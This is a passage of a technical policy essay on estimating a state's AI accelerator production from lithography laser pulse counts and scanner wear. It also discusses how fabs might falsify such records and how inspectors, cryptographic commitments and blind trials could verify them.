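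AEI's estimate of Chinese capacity provides a rough check. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners in 2024, and AEI assumes that about 90 went to China. Each scanner has a theoretical maximum of 2.4 million passes a year, so 90 could make 216 million. At 40 passes per wafer, that is enough for 5.4 million wafers a year, which is consistent with AEI's estimate of "several million" wafer starts.

The number of wafers that inspectors infer from a pulse count depends heavily on the fab's process. AEI estimates that a Chinese fab needs one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. If inspectors assumed that each critical layer took two exposures when the fab had used four, their wafer estimate for those layers would be nearly double the true number. They would need the fab's process documents for each year, since a fab may change how it splits a layer into exposures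 as the process matures.

The table follows a trillion pulses through two kinds of line. The figure of 20 EUV passes for a three-nanometre wafer is an assumption.

| Step | Chinese seven-nanometre-class line, ArF immersion | Leading three-nanometre line, EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Pulses | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Pulses per pass | 25,000 | 400,000 |
| Passes | 40 million | 2.5 million |
| Passes per wafer on this type of scanner | 40 | 20 |
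| Finished wafers | 1 million | 125,000 |

At 4 billion pulses a month, one excimer laser would take about 21 years to fire a trillion pulses, so the total in the Chinese column would come from several scanners. The EUV result could be from about 75,000 to 195,000 wafers, depending on which of the two estimates of pulses per pass is more accurate.

A leading fab also exposes each wafer many times in ArF scanners, which use excimer lasers, so inspectors could use those scanners to make a second estimate of the number of wafers. If the ArF estimate were much higher than the EUV estimate, they could check whether they had missed an EUV scanner or whether the ArF scanners had also printed other products.

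### Why pulses cannot identify the product

A scanner sends the same kind of pulses through the same lens whether the mask carries a phone processor, a memory chip or an accelerator. ASML expects customers to use its NXT:2150i for critical layers in both memory and logic. Memory and logic fabs are usually separate, so inspectors can often tell from a scanner's location which of the two it was used for. They cannot use location to distinguish phone processors from accelerators, which often come from the same line.

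SMIC makes phone processors and AI accelerators on the same processes. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, report that it makes both Huawei's Kirin processors and its Ascend accelerators on seven-nanometre-class processes. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, describes a teardown of a newer Kirin chip made on N+3, SMIC's latest process in that class.

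The scanner's illumination settings affect where its lens compacts, but this is unlikely to help distinguish AI accelerators from other logic chips made on the same process, because they go through much the same layers with similar settings. Reactor inspectors have a similar problem, and may be able to tell plutonium production from tritium production to some extent, but nobody appears to have found a comparable signal for chips.

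SMIC's published accounts do not settle the question either. Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026) gives the company's quarterly revenue by application: 44 percent from consumer electronics, 17 percent from smartphones, 17 percent from industrial and automotive customers, 16 percent from computers and tablets, and 7 percent from connected and wearable devices. SMIC credited demand for AI-related chips for part of its growth, but none of the five categories is for accelerators. The figures also cover all of SMIC's processes, most of which are much older than the seven-nanometre process.

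A scanner can also serve more than one production line. At one SMIC site, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala found an overhead track that can carry wafers between an advanced fab and a neighbouring fab that officially runs only older processes. If wafers move between the two, an inspector who counted pulses only in the advanced fab would miss some of their passes through the scanners.

### Accelerators' share of output

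Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed public estimate of China's advanced capacity in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. They put SMIC's capacity at seven nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call this conservative and think Huawei's own fabs could soon add a great deal more. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC as a whole ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. If its advanced lines ran at the same rate, SMIC would process about 675,000 advanced wafers a year with a capacity of 60,000 a month.

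The number of working accelerator dies those wafers provide depends on the size of the die and on the yield, the share of dies that work. Suppose each accelerator die fills a whole field, the largest size possible. About 60 whole fields fit on a wafer, since many of the 96 fields overlap its edge. AEI gives yields as low as 20 percent for SMIC's five-nanometre process. At that yield, which is probably too pessimistic for seven nanometres, each wafer gives about 12 good dies.

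AEI reports that Huawei aimed to make 1.6 million logic dies in 2026. At 12 good dies per wafer, that would take about 133,000 wafers, or 20 percent of SMIC's estimated output. At twice that yield, it would take 10 percent. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues allow for up to 20,000 wafers a month, a third of the 2026 capacity, and say this would produce millions of Ascend dies a month. That is hardly possible, because even two million dies would require 100 good dies per wafer. With perfect yield and no wasted edge, each die could then be no larger than about 700 square millimetres. At 12 good dies per wafer, the same capacity would produce 2.9 million dies a year, so they may have meant millions a year.

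The accelerators' share is also uncertain because designers other than Huawei compete for wafers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe limited manufacturing capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design ability. If several of those designers obtained wafers, the share would be higher than Huawei's target suggests.

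More is known about the leading EUV lines, but AI's share of their wafers is changing quickly. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) cites an estimate that AI will take about 60 percent of TSMC's three-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. The same number of pulses would therefore print 43 percent more AI wafers in 2027 than in 2026. IFP also reports estimates of TSMC's three-nanometre capacity at the end of 2026 ranging from 140,000 to 200,000 wafers a month. TSMC says its recent processes share 85 to 90 percent of their tools, so a single scanner may have printed wafers for several processes.

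Neither the shares nor the capacity estimates are close to the 5 percent accuracy that a deep cut in chips would require. Inspectors might try to subtract the wafers used for all other products from the total, for example by counting Huawei's phones and working out how many wafers their processors had used, but subtraction magnifies relative errors. If accelerators take a share *a* of the wafers and inspectors know all the other products exactly, a relative error *e* in the total becomes an error of *e*/*a* in the accelerators. With a share of 20 percent, a 12 percent error in total wafers becomes a 60 percent error in accelerators. To count accelerators to within 5 percent, inspectors would need to know the total to within 1 percent at that share, or within 3 percent at a share of 60 percent.

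It can also take a long time for wafers to become finished accelerators. Each accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies for about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2025, but expected Huawei to ship only 805,000, including some with TSMC dies, because it lacked HBM. A count of exposed wafers might therefore imply more accelerators than have been finished, but it could still matter to an agreement because the remaining dies could go into accelerators later.

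### An error budget

The table lists the errors in estimating chip production on a seven-nanometre-class line when inspectors know its pulse count exactly. The error sizes are rough assumptions, because nobody appears to have tested such an estimate.

| Source of error | Assumed size | Does it shrink over many scanners? |
|---|---|---|
| Past scan speeds, pulse rates and doses | 15% | Yes, if scanners had different histories |
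| Calibration pulses, test wafers and rework | 5% | Mostly |
| Reference measurement of pulses per pass | 5% | No |
| Passes per finished wafer | 10% | No |
| Yield | 15% | No |
| Accelerators' share of wafers | 50% | No |

As with several reactors, adding scanners reduces only the errors that differ between them. For 16 scanners with equal output, the 15 and 5 percent errors in the first two rows combine to 15.8 percent, which then shrinks to a quarter of that, or about 4 percent. The shared errors of 5 and 10 percent in the next two rows combine to 11.2 percent, however many scanners there are.

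| Quantity | Error from one scanner | Error from 16 scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Finished wafers | 19% | 12% |
| Working dies, if every wafer carries accelerators | 24% | 19% |
| Working accelerator dies | 56% | 54% |

The calculation is only approximate for errors as large as 50 percent, but most of the error in the accelerator estimate clearly comes from uncertainty about the accelerators' share of wafers. Measuring more scanners therefore improves the wafer estimate but barely improves the accelerator estimate.

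Even the wafer estimate improves with more scanners only if their histories differ. A fab usually runs the same recipes on all its machines, so if inspectors misjudge the recipes of past years, their estimates for every scanner will be off in the same direction. If the whole 15 percent error is shared, the estimate from 16 scanners has an error of 19 percent, about the same as the estimate from one.

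If inspectors had to estimate the number of pulses from worn electrodes, the error for 16 scanners would rise from 12 to about 16 percent. Most of the increase would come from the shared uncertainty in electrode wear per joule.

### The most a fab could have made

If inspectors know nothing about the product mix, they can still assume that every wafer carried accelerators. The largest possible number of dies is then

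*M* = *P* × *d* / (*p* × *n*)

where *P* is the total number of pulses, *d* is the number of dies on a wafer, *p* is the smallest possible number of pulses per pass, and *n* is the smallest possible number of passes per wafer. For an illustration, take 21,000 pulses, which ignores the width of the slit, and 24 passes, which counts only a dozen layers exposed twice each. A trillion pulses could then have exposed at most about 2 million wafers, carrying 119 million field-sized dies if every one worked.

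With central estimates of 40 passes per wafer, a 20 percent yield and a 20 percent share for accelerators, a trillion pulses would produce about 2.4 million working accelerator dies, a fiftieth of the limit. Inspectors could lower the limit by checking the fab's actual yields and layer counts, but they could not remove the remaining factor of five, which comes from the accelerator share, without knowing the product mix. They would also need to confirm that the laser had not run at a low pulse rate, which would reduce *p* and raise the limit. If the dies were smaller than a field, inspectors would have to count fields instead, because two half-size dies can do the same work as one large die.

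The limit becomes less useful as more scanners might have contributed. By the same central figures, Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies for 2026 would take about 5.3 million immersion passes and 133 billion pulses, which one busy laser could fire in less than three years. AEI puts China's fleet of immersion scanners at several hundred. If 300 of them fired 48 billion pulses each in a year, Huawei's dies would account for less than 1 percent of those pulses, and a 5 percent error in the fleet's pulse count would be more than five times the number of pulses Huawei needed. Inspectors would therefore have to establish which scanners had worked on advanced wafers before they could learn much about accelerators from a limit based on pulses.

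Knowing when a scanner fired its pulses would tighten the limit further. According to AEI, SMIC was selling seven-nanometre chips by 2022. Pulses fired before SMIC had developed that process could not have printed such chips, but inspectors would need logs or dated parts to distinguish those pulses from later ones.

Memory supply may limit accelerator production more tightly than pulses do. In September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimated that China had obtained 13 million HBM stacks from abroad, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C accelerators. They expected CXMT, China's main HBM maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for another 250,000 to 300,000. Together, these stacks would support about 1.9 million accelerators, not counting smuggled memory or designs that use slower memory. By comparison, SMIC's estimated 675,000 advanced wafers a year could hold enough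 dies for 20 million two-die accelerators if every die worked.

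## How the record could be lost or faked, and how inspectors could protect it

A state that wanted to hide AI chips would most likely declare fewer exposures than its fabs made. To make the machines match the declaration, it could throw worn parts away, which is usually much easier than changing the wear on them. Inspectors could trace every part that suppliers shipped and keep spent parts in sealed storage. They would still learn nothing from the wear in a scanner they did not know about.

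### Discarded and swapped parts

Fabs routinely send worn chambers back to suppliers for refurbishment, so a missing chamber is not in itself evidence of cheating. Suppose a laser has fired 480 billion pulses in ten years and used seven chambers. The fab could report only half the pulses and three or four chambers, and the wear on the chamber now in the laser would be consistent with both the false report and the true history.

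Serial numbers offer one check. Inspectors could take a foreign supplier's list of the chambers it had shipped to the fab and ask the fab to account for each one. A Chinese supplier's list might be false, but the numbers on the chambers themselves could still help. Suppose a factory numbers its chambers in order from 1, and inspectors come across a random sample of *k* chambers, the highest of which is number *m*. The best estimate of how many the factory has made is

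*m* × (1 + 1/*k*) − 1

If inspectors see 20 chambers and the highest serial number is 630, the estimated total is about 660 chambers, with a standard error of about 5 percent. Allied statisticians estimated German tank production this way during the Second World War. If each chamber lasted 70 billion pulses and each laser used two at a time, 660 chambers would account for up to 23 trillion pulses. The estimate would be wrong if the factory skipped serial numbers or if the state chose which chambers the inspectors saw.

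Some gaps in the records will be innocent. Göttsche's *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* notes that Britain no longer has many of the records from the early years of its nuclear weapons programme, and that some of the surviving figures lack units.

Once an agreement took effect, inspectors could require fabs to hand over every spent chamber. They would need to keep only the electrodes, so the supplier could still reuse the rest. At the rates of use described earlier, 300 scanners with two-chamber lasers would wear out about 400 chambers a year, which is few enough to store.

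Stored parts would also let inspectors measure again later with better methods, as they did in South Africa after it gave up its nuclear weapons. At first they could not rule out that the country had made more highly enriched uranium than it declared, because nobody knew exactly how much uranium-235 remained in the waste. By South Africa's own calculation, the uncertainty was 526 kilograms of uranium-235. Because the waste still existed, inspectors could take new measurements, and after several years they could account for all the highly enriched uranium.

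A fab could replace a worn chamber with a less worn one from another laser, instead of discarding the worn chamber and declaring nothing. The line-narrowing module and the laser's second chamber might then show too much wear for the declared history, so the fab would have to swap those as well. It could also fit new electrodes inside the old housing. Inspectors who relied on the housing's serial number would miss this, so manufacturers should mark the electrodes too.

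The lens is harder to swap, but a state could move a whole scanner, taking a lightly used one from a fab that makes older kinds of chips and installing it on the advanced line before inspectors arrived. Fedasiuk and Torres value the roughly 90 immersion scanners China bought in 2024 at $5 billion to $7 billion, or about $55 million to $80 million each, so moving a scanner would be much cheaper than buying one. Inspectors could make this harder by tagging every scanner in the country within a few days and only then choosing which to examine.

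Inspectors should also remove the parts themselves. Wood and colleagues thought it very unlikely that a reactor operator could pass off graphite from a replaceable sleeve as graphite from the permanent core, because the samples are much longer than the sleeves are thick. A chamber taken from a storeroom shelf has no similar safeguard against substitution.

Getting rid of hundreds of chambers would also involve many technicians, any of whom might reveal it. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for verifying claims about chip production.

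### Erasing the wear

A fab could clean or recoat a collector to remove most signs of use, though implanted tin might survive cleaning. Inspectors should therefore treat a clean collector as missing evidence rather than as a sign that the source was little used. They should also check for cleaning or recoating in the records of the company that would have done the work.

Strong heat could erase the compaction in a scanner's lens, as it has in laboratory samples. The state would have to take the lens apart, heat each element, and then restore the coatings, surfaces and alignment, which the heat would probably ruin. Only a lens manufacturer is likely to have the skills, and replacing the lens might be easier.

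A state that planned its concealment early could avoid some of the wear by printing each wafer with more but weaker pulses, which would compact the lens less. The electrodes would still wear with every pulse, though, so an examiner who measured both parts might notice that the electrodes had worn faster than the lens.

### Altered counters and logs

Changing a number in a computer is easier than any of this. Fetter warned in 1993 that a state could alter computer files easily and without detection. He thought experts could probably authenticate old paper records from the composition of the paper and ink, but that method would not work on a scanner's digital logs.

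Inspectors could compare the pulse count in the log with an estimate based on the chamber's wear. If the estimate from one chamber has a standard error of 14 percent, they would probably want it to exceed the log by about twice that, or 28 percent, before accusing anyone. They would then catch a fab that had deleted more than about 22 percent of its pulses. Because all the estimates use the same figure for wear per joule, examining many chambers would not remove the 10 percent error in that figure, and a fab that deleted a sixth of the pulses from every log might escape. If a sixth of a state's AI chips went uncounted as a result, a 90 percent cut in the counted chips would leave the state with a quarter of its chips instead of a tenth.

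A forger would have to alter more than one log, because a fab's software also records which machine processed each batch of wafers, when, and what later measurements showed. These records would all have to be changed consistently, along with any copies held elsewhere. Cymer (2011) introduced SmartPulse, a monitoring product that reports light-source data for each wafer. Where fabs used it, a surviving copy of the data might let inspectors count wafer passes directly, without estimating pulses per pass.

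Cryptography could stop a state from changing its records undetected. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and nobody can feasibly find a different file that gives the same string. A state can therefore publish the string, keep the file secret, and later prove that the file has not changed. Philippe, Glaser and Felten's *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* applies this to North Korea, which may fear that a full list of its nuclear sites would serve as a target list. North Korea would hash the entry for each site, then combine the hashes in pairs until a single string stood for the whole declaration. It could then reveal one site at a time and prove that each entry had been in the original. Each entry would also include a random number from the other side, to prove that North Korea had not prepared the entry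 before receiving that number.

The same scheme could cover a fab's scanner logs. The state would publish one string for all its logs, and inspectors would then choose which scanners to examine and ask to see only the logs from those scanners. If the state had to commit to its logs before the inspectors measured any wear, it could not adjust the logs to fit the measurements. Philippe and colleagues also suggest including a hash of the previous commitment in each new one, which would prevent a state from later rewriting part of the sequence.

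*TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, a blog post by nacicankaya, proposes a similar safeguard for finished chips, in which TSMC would publish a hash of its records of the identification numbers it burns into each chip. This would cost almost nothing, reveal no sensitive data and expose any later tampering, including by an insider. A hash published now would be more credible than one published after a dispute had begun. But it would not expose records that were already false when TSMC published the hash. Nacicankaya calls that threat somewhat contrived. It is more plausible for a fab controlled by the state under inspection, which would have a motive to falsify its logs before publishing a hash of them.

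All of these records would be more precise than wear if no one had falsified them. Intact laser logs could give the exact number of pulses, while worn parts would give it only to within 14 to 30 percent, by the estimates in earlier sections. Inspectors should therefore estimate production from the records and use wear to check whether the records have been falsified. Records that a foreign supplier holds deserve the most weight, because the state cannot easily alter them. Wear matters most where the fab, its suppliers and its service technicians all answer to the same government.

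### Scanners nobody declared

Three undeclared immersion scanners could expose all the dies in Huawei's 2026 target if each ran near the theoretical limit of 2.4 million passes a year. By the central figures used earlier, the target would take about 5.3 million immersion passes. If China has 300 immersion scanners, three are only 1 percent of the fleet.

Those three scanners would still need the rest of a fab around them. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a fab that can make frontier AI chips is today too large and complex to build in secret. A known fab could more plausibly hold extra scanners, especially if it claims to make only older kinds of chips. Patel and colleagues write in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that a company can have tools delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any fab. They also describe Pengjin, a start-up that was free to import most foreign equipment and was building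 a cleanroom across the street from an advanced chipmaker that was under US restrictions. They conclude that export officials should assume they cannot control how a machine is used once it is in China.

Warehouses may also contain many unused scanners. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion. Inspectors should tag these too, because a scanner with no wear could later expose millions of wafers.

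Sales records are the best starting point for counting scanners. ASML makes about 90 percent of the immersion scanners sold worldwide, so its sales records should cover most of the machines in China. Fedasiuk and Torres report that scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months and that ASML often does this on site, so its service records may also show where the machines went. These records won't include scanners that China builds itself.

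Shipments of spare parts provide another check. Suppose suppliers shipped 1,000 chambers to a country over five years, but the known lasers account for only 900. The other 100 would be enough to run about 15 busy lasers for those five years. The fabs might have stockpiled the missing chambers, in which case they could show them to the inspectors.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a similar problem in nuclear inspections. The early system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments then gave inspectors more power to investigate suspicious sites, and the strengthened system has had no known major failures. Most AI proposals do not go that far with fabs. Of the eight that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, six would track chip production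 but only three would include fab inspections.

### Inflating the record

A state might instead want its fabs to appear busier than they were. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let an international council limit total annual production of AI chips. If negotiators divided such a limit according to past output, each state would have a reason to exaggerate its own. A state could also use an inflated record at a declared fab to pass off as legitimate any chips that it had smuggled in or made at a hidden fab. But the incentive would reverse in a deal that required each state to destroy a share of its counted chips, because a state that claimed nonexistent chips would have to destroy more of its real ones.

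The cheapest way to inflate the record would be to install worn parts from other machines. A fab could also fire its lasers with no wafer in the scanner. At 25,000 pulses per pass and 40 passes per wafer, each seven-nanometre-class wafer takes about a million pulses, so faking 100,000 wafers would take 100 billion. A laser firing nonstop at 6,000 pulses a second would need 193 days, wear out about three chambers across both of its stages, and use only about 140 megawatt-hours of electricity for the discharges.

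The fab's main loss would be production. If a shutter kept the light out of the scanner, the chambers would wear but the lens would not, and inspectors could notice the mismatch. To wear the lens as well, the fab would have to send light through the scanner when the scanner could have been exposing wafers. In 193 days at the theoretical limit, a scanner could expose about 32,000 wafers 40 times each. The fab would therefore give up roughly one real wafer for every three it faked, or none if the scanner would have been idle anyway.

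Faking EUV exposures would use up more parts. At 400,000 pulses per pass and 20 passes per wafer, 100,000 wafers would take 800 billion pulses. A source firing 60,000 times a second would need 154 days to produce them and would use up eight collectors if each lasted 100 billion pulses.

A fab could wear the lens faster by using stronger pulses, but the wear on the lens would then indicate more pulses than the wear on the chambers. Purchases would also reveal extra production, because 100,000 extra wafers require 100,000 discs of silicon and enough resist to coat each disc dozens of times. The state would have to fake sales records for both materials, and foreign firms supply some of them.

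### Forging a part and throwing it away

A record needs protection against both forgery and disposal, and the parts differ in how much they have of each.

| Record | Can the state fake it? | Can the state get rid of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor graphite | Very hard: several isotope ratios would have to match the same false history | Hard: the core is large, radioactive and permanent |
| Scanner lens | Hard to remove wear, easier to add it | Costly: the state would have to replace the lens or hide the scanner |
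| Discharge chamber | Hard to remove wear; adding it takes time and parts | Easy: fabs replace chambers routinely |
| EUV collector | Easy to remove most wear by cleaning or recoating | Easy |
| Pulse log | Easy, unless someone else has a copy or a hash | Easy, unless someone else has a copy |

Even graphite, though hard to dispose of in practice, isn't fully protected, since a state can dismantle a reactor. Wood and colleagues note that the isotopes in the blocks would survive, but inspectors might no longer know each block's position in the core, which they need to calculate the total. At the time, Russia planned to keep its cores intact.

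A spent chamber is hard to forge but easy to discard. If a state has already scrapped its old chambers, inspectors can't recover the evidence they held.

### Secrets, contamination and downtime

Even a state with no violations to hide would have reasons to keep inspectors out of its scanners. According to Baker, negotiators of nuclear inspections were under pressure to protect state and commercial secrets and to limit costs and disruption. A fab's most sensitive information would be its resist doses and the number of passes per layer. Inspectors need these figures to estimate wafer output from pulse counts, but competitors would like to know them too. The lens design is also secret, but it belongs to the manufacturer, so ASML and its lens supplier might object to an inspection that the fab had accepted.

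Opening a machine can also damage it. In an EUV scanner, a few atomic layers of carbon on each mirror noticeably reduce output, so dirt let in by inspectors could reduce the fab's production long after they left. The production lost while a scanner is out of use is easier to estimate. A scanner running at the theoretical limit would lose 200,000 passes in a month's stoppage, equivalent to the immersion exposures for 5,000 seven-nanometre-class wafers.

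Inspectors could avoid most of this by examining chambers and collectors that the fab had already removed for its own reasons, and by taking apart lenses only from retired scanners. Experience with nuclear reactors suggests that access can affect the cost more than the measurements do. Wood and colleagues report that sampling a closed reactor at Hanford would have cost nearly $1 million, about seven times as much as at Trawsfynydd, because safety rules were stricter and workers would have had to remove the metal liners from the fuel channels.

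Limits on servicing could weaken the evidence from Chinese fabs. According to Patel and colleagues, US rules already barred Americans from servicing restricted equipment in 2024, so Cymer's records of lasers on China's advanced lines may have gaps. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026 and still only a proposal in early December, would go further. IO+ reports that it would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match US restrictions or face American enforcement, and that it could end ASML's servicing of its existing machines in China. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that the Dutch prime minister called the bill "extremely unwise".

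A full ban would stop ASML and Cymer from adding to their service records, which are among the few records that China does not control. Chinese fabs would probably turn to domestic chambers, whose wear rates inspectors do not know, and take parts from one scanner to repair another. IO+ also reports that chip yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. Inspectors would then have to estimate how much the number of working chips per pulse had changed. A ban might still slow China's chip production enough to be worthwhile, but its supporters should weigh the loss of evidence against that benefit. An agreement could instead allow servicing on condition that the fab returned its spent parts and shared its pulse counts.

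### A blind trial

Nobody should rely on any of these methods before testing it on machines whose history is known. The graphite method became credible through the blind test at Trawsfynydd. Wood and colleagues argue that all the sources of error appear and interact only in a full-scale test.

An equivalent trial for lithography could work as follows:

1. A cooperating fab, outside any dispute, provides used chambers and collectors and a few retired scanners.
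2. The fab gives the pulse and wafer counts to a third party and publishes a hash of them, so that nobody can change them later.
3. The analysts receive only what inspectors would have in a hostile country, and estimate the number of pulses with a stated margin of error.
4. They then receive the service records and recipes, and make a second estimate of pulses and a first estimate of wafers.
5. The third party reveals the true counts.

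Comparing the two pulse estimates would show how much the method depends on the fab's help. The Trawsfynydd trial could not measure this dependence because the analysts had the operating history from the start.

A second round should test whether the analysts can detect deception. The organisers could swap some chambers, recoat some mirrors and alter some logs, then ask the analysts which histories were false. They should leave other parts untouched to check for false alarms, because a method that often led analysts to accuse honest fabs would be useless.

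The trial would need to test many chambers, since a single good result may be luck. Ten chambers of each of three models would be a reasonable start. If the errors that vary between chambers are about 10 percent, averaging ten chambers reduces them to about 3 percent. The organisers could then measure any error shared by all chambers of a model to within about 3 percent, and inspectors could correct for it later. This measurement might be the trial's most valuable result, because most of the shared error comes from wear per joule, which no public data establish well.

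A less successful nuclear test shows that estimates can agree and still be wrong. In *Isotope Ratio Method Analysis of the Ford Nuclear Reactor*, Cliff, Frank and colleagues (2005) applied the isotope method to a small research reactor at the University of Michigan. They measured boron and chlorine ratios at five points on a metal plate beside the core, and used them to estimate how much energy the reactor had produced since the plate was installed. The results from the two elements were within about 3 percent of each other at every point, but the average was 16 percent above the university's own figure of about 4,800 megawatt-days. The researchers concluded that their model needed more detail about how operators had run the reactor. For example, it had not explicitly included the fuel arrangement. Both estimates relied on the same model, so comparing them could not reveal its errors. Estimates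 from the wear on a laser's two chambers could share an error in the same way if examiners used one wrong figure for both.

China would probably not trust a trial conducted entirely by others. Wood and colleagues expected the same of Russia, and suggested that Russian institutes test the graphite method themselves, on material that revealed nothing about the country's plutonium total. Chinese laboratories could test new Chinese-made chambers on their own laser. The test would show how quickly the electrodes wear, but not how much any fab had produced.

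### Recording future exposures

Inspectors could get a much better record of future exposures by installing a device made for that purpose. For example, they could put a small piece of silica glass in a sealed holder and use a partly reflecting plate to send it a fixed share of the laser's beam. They would cut several other pieces from the same melt, expose some to known numbers of pulses, and keep one in the dark for comparison. They would then know the glass's starting state and how fast exposure changes it, which they rarely know for a lens. No design for such a device appears to be public.

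The signal would be large. A busy laser fires about 48 billion pulses a year. If each pulse delivered 1 millijoule per square centimetre to the sample over 40 nanoseconds, the dose formula for lenses would give a total of 1,200. With a typical *k* of 0.2, the glass would become denser by about 7 parts per million if the exponent is 0.5, or 29 parts per million if it is 0.7. Birefringence measurements can detect a few parts per billion. The pulses would also be about ten times as strong as those in a projection lens, so compaction should outweigh the expansion that makes real lenses hard to read.

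The sample still wouldn't give an exact count. Suppose the exponent is 0.5 and inspectors know the compaction and *k* to within 2 percent each, and the pulse energy density to within 5 percent. If the errors are independent, the pulse count is uncertain by √(4² + 4² + 10²), or about 11 percent. An electronic counter with its own light sensor would be far more precise, but someone might hack it. Glass contains no software, so inspectors could seal the sample and the counter in the same holder and use the sample to check the counter.

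A fab could try to block the light to the sample, or heat the glass to undo some of the compaction. The holder would therefore need a seal that breaks visibly and an indicator that changes colour permanently if heated. A second sample inside the scanner, near the wafer, would help detect dummy firing, because pulses fired against a closed shutter would mark only the first sample. Replacing both samples every year would also show which year the exposures happened in, which a single lens cannot show.

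This approach works less well for EUV sources, because hydrogen, tin and heat would affect any sample near the plasma. For these sources, inspectors would do better to use a sealed electronic counter and regularly weigh the tin in the catcher.

Sealed samples can record only what happens after inspectors install them. For earlier years, the most urgent step is to stop destroying evidence, which can be done without a treaty. Cymer, Gigaphoton and the companies that recoat collectors could measure returned parts before refurbishing them and keep the worn electrodes they now scrap.
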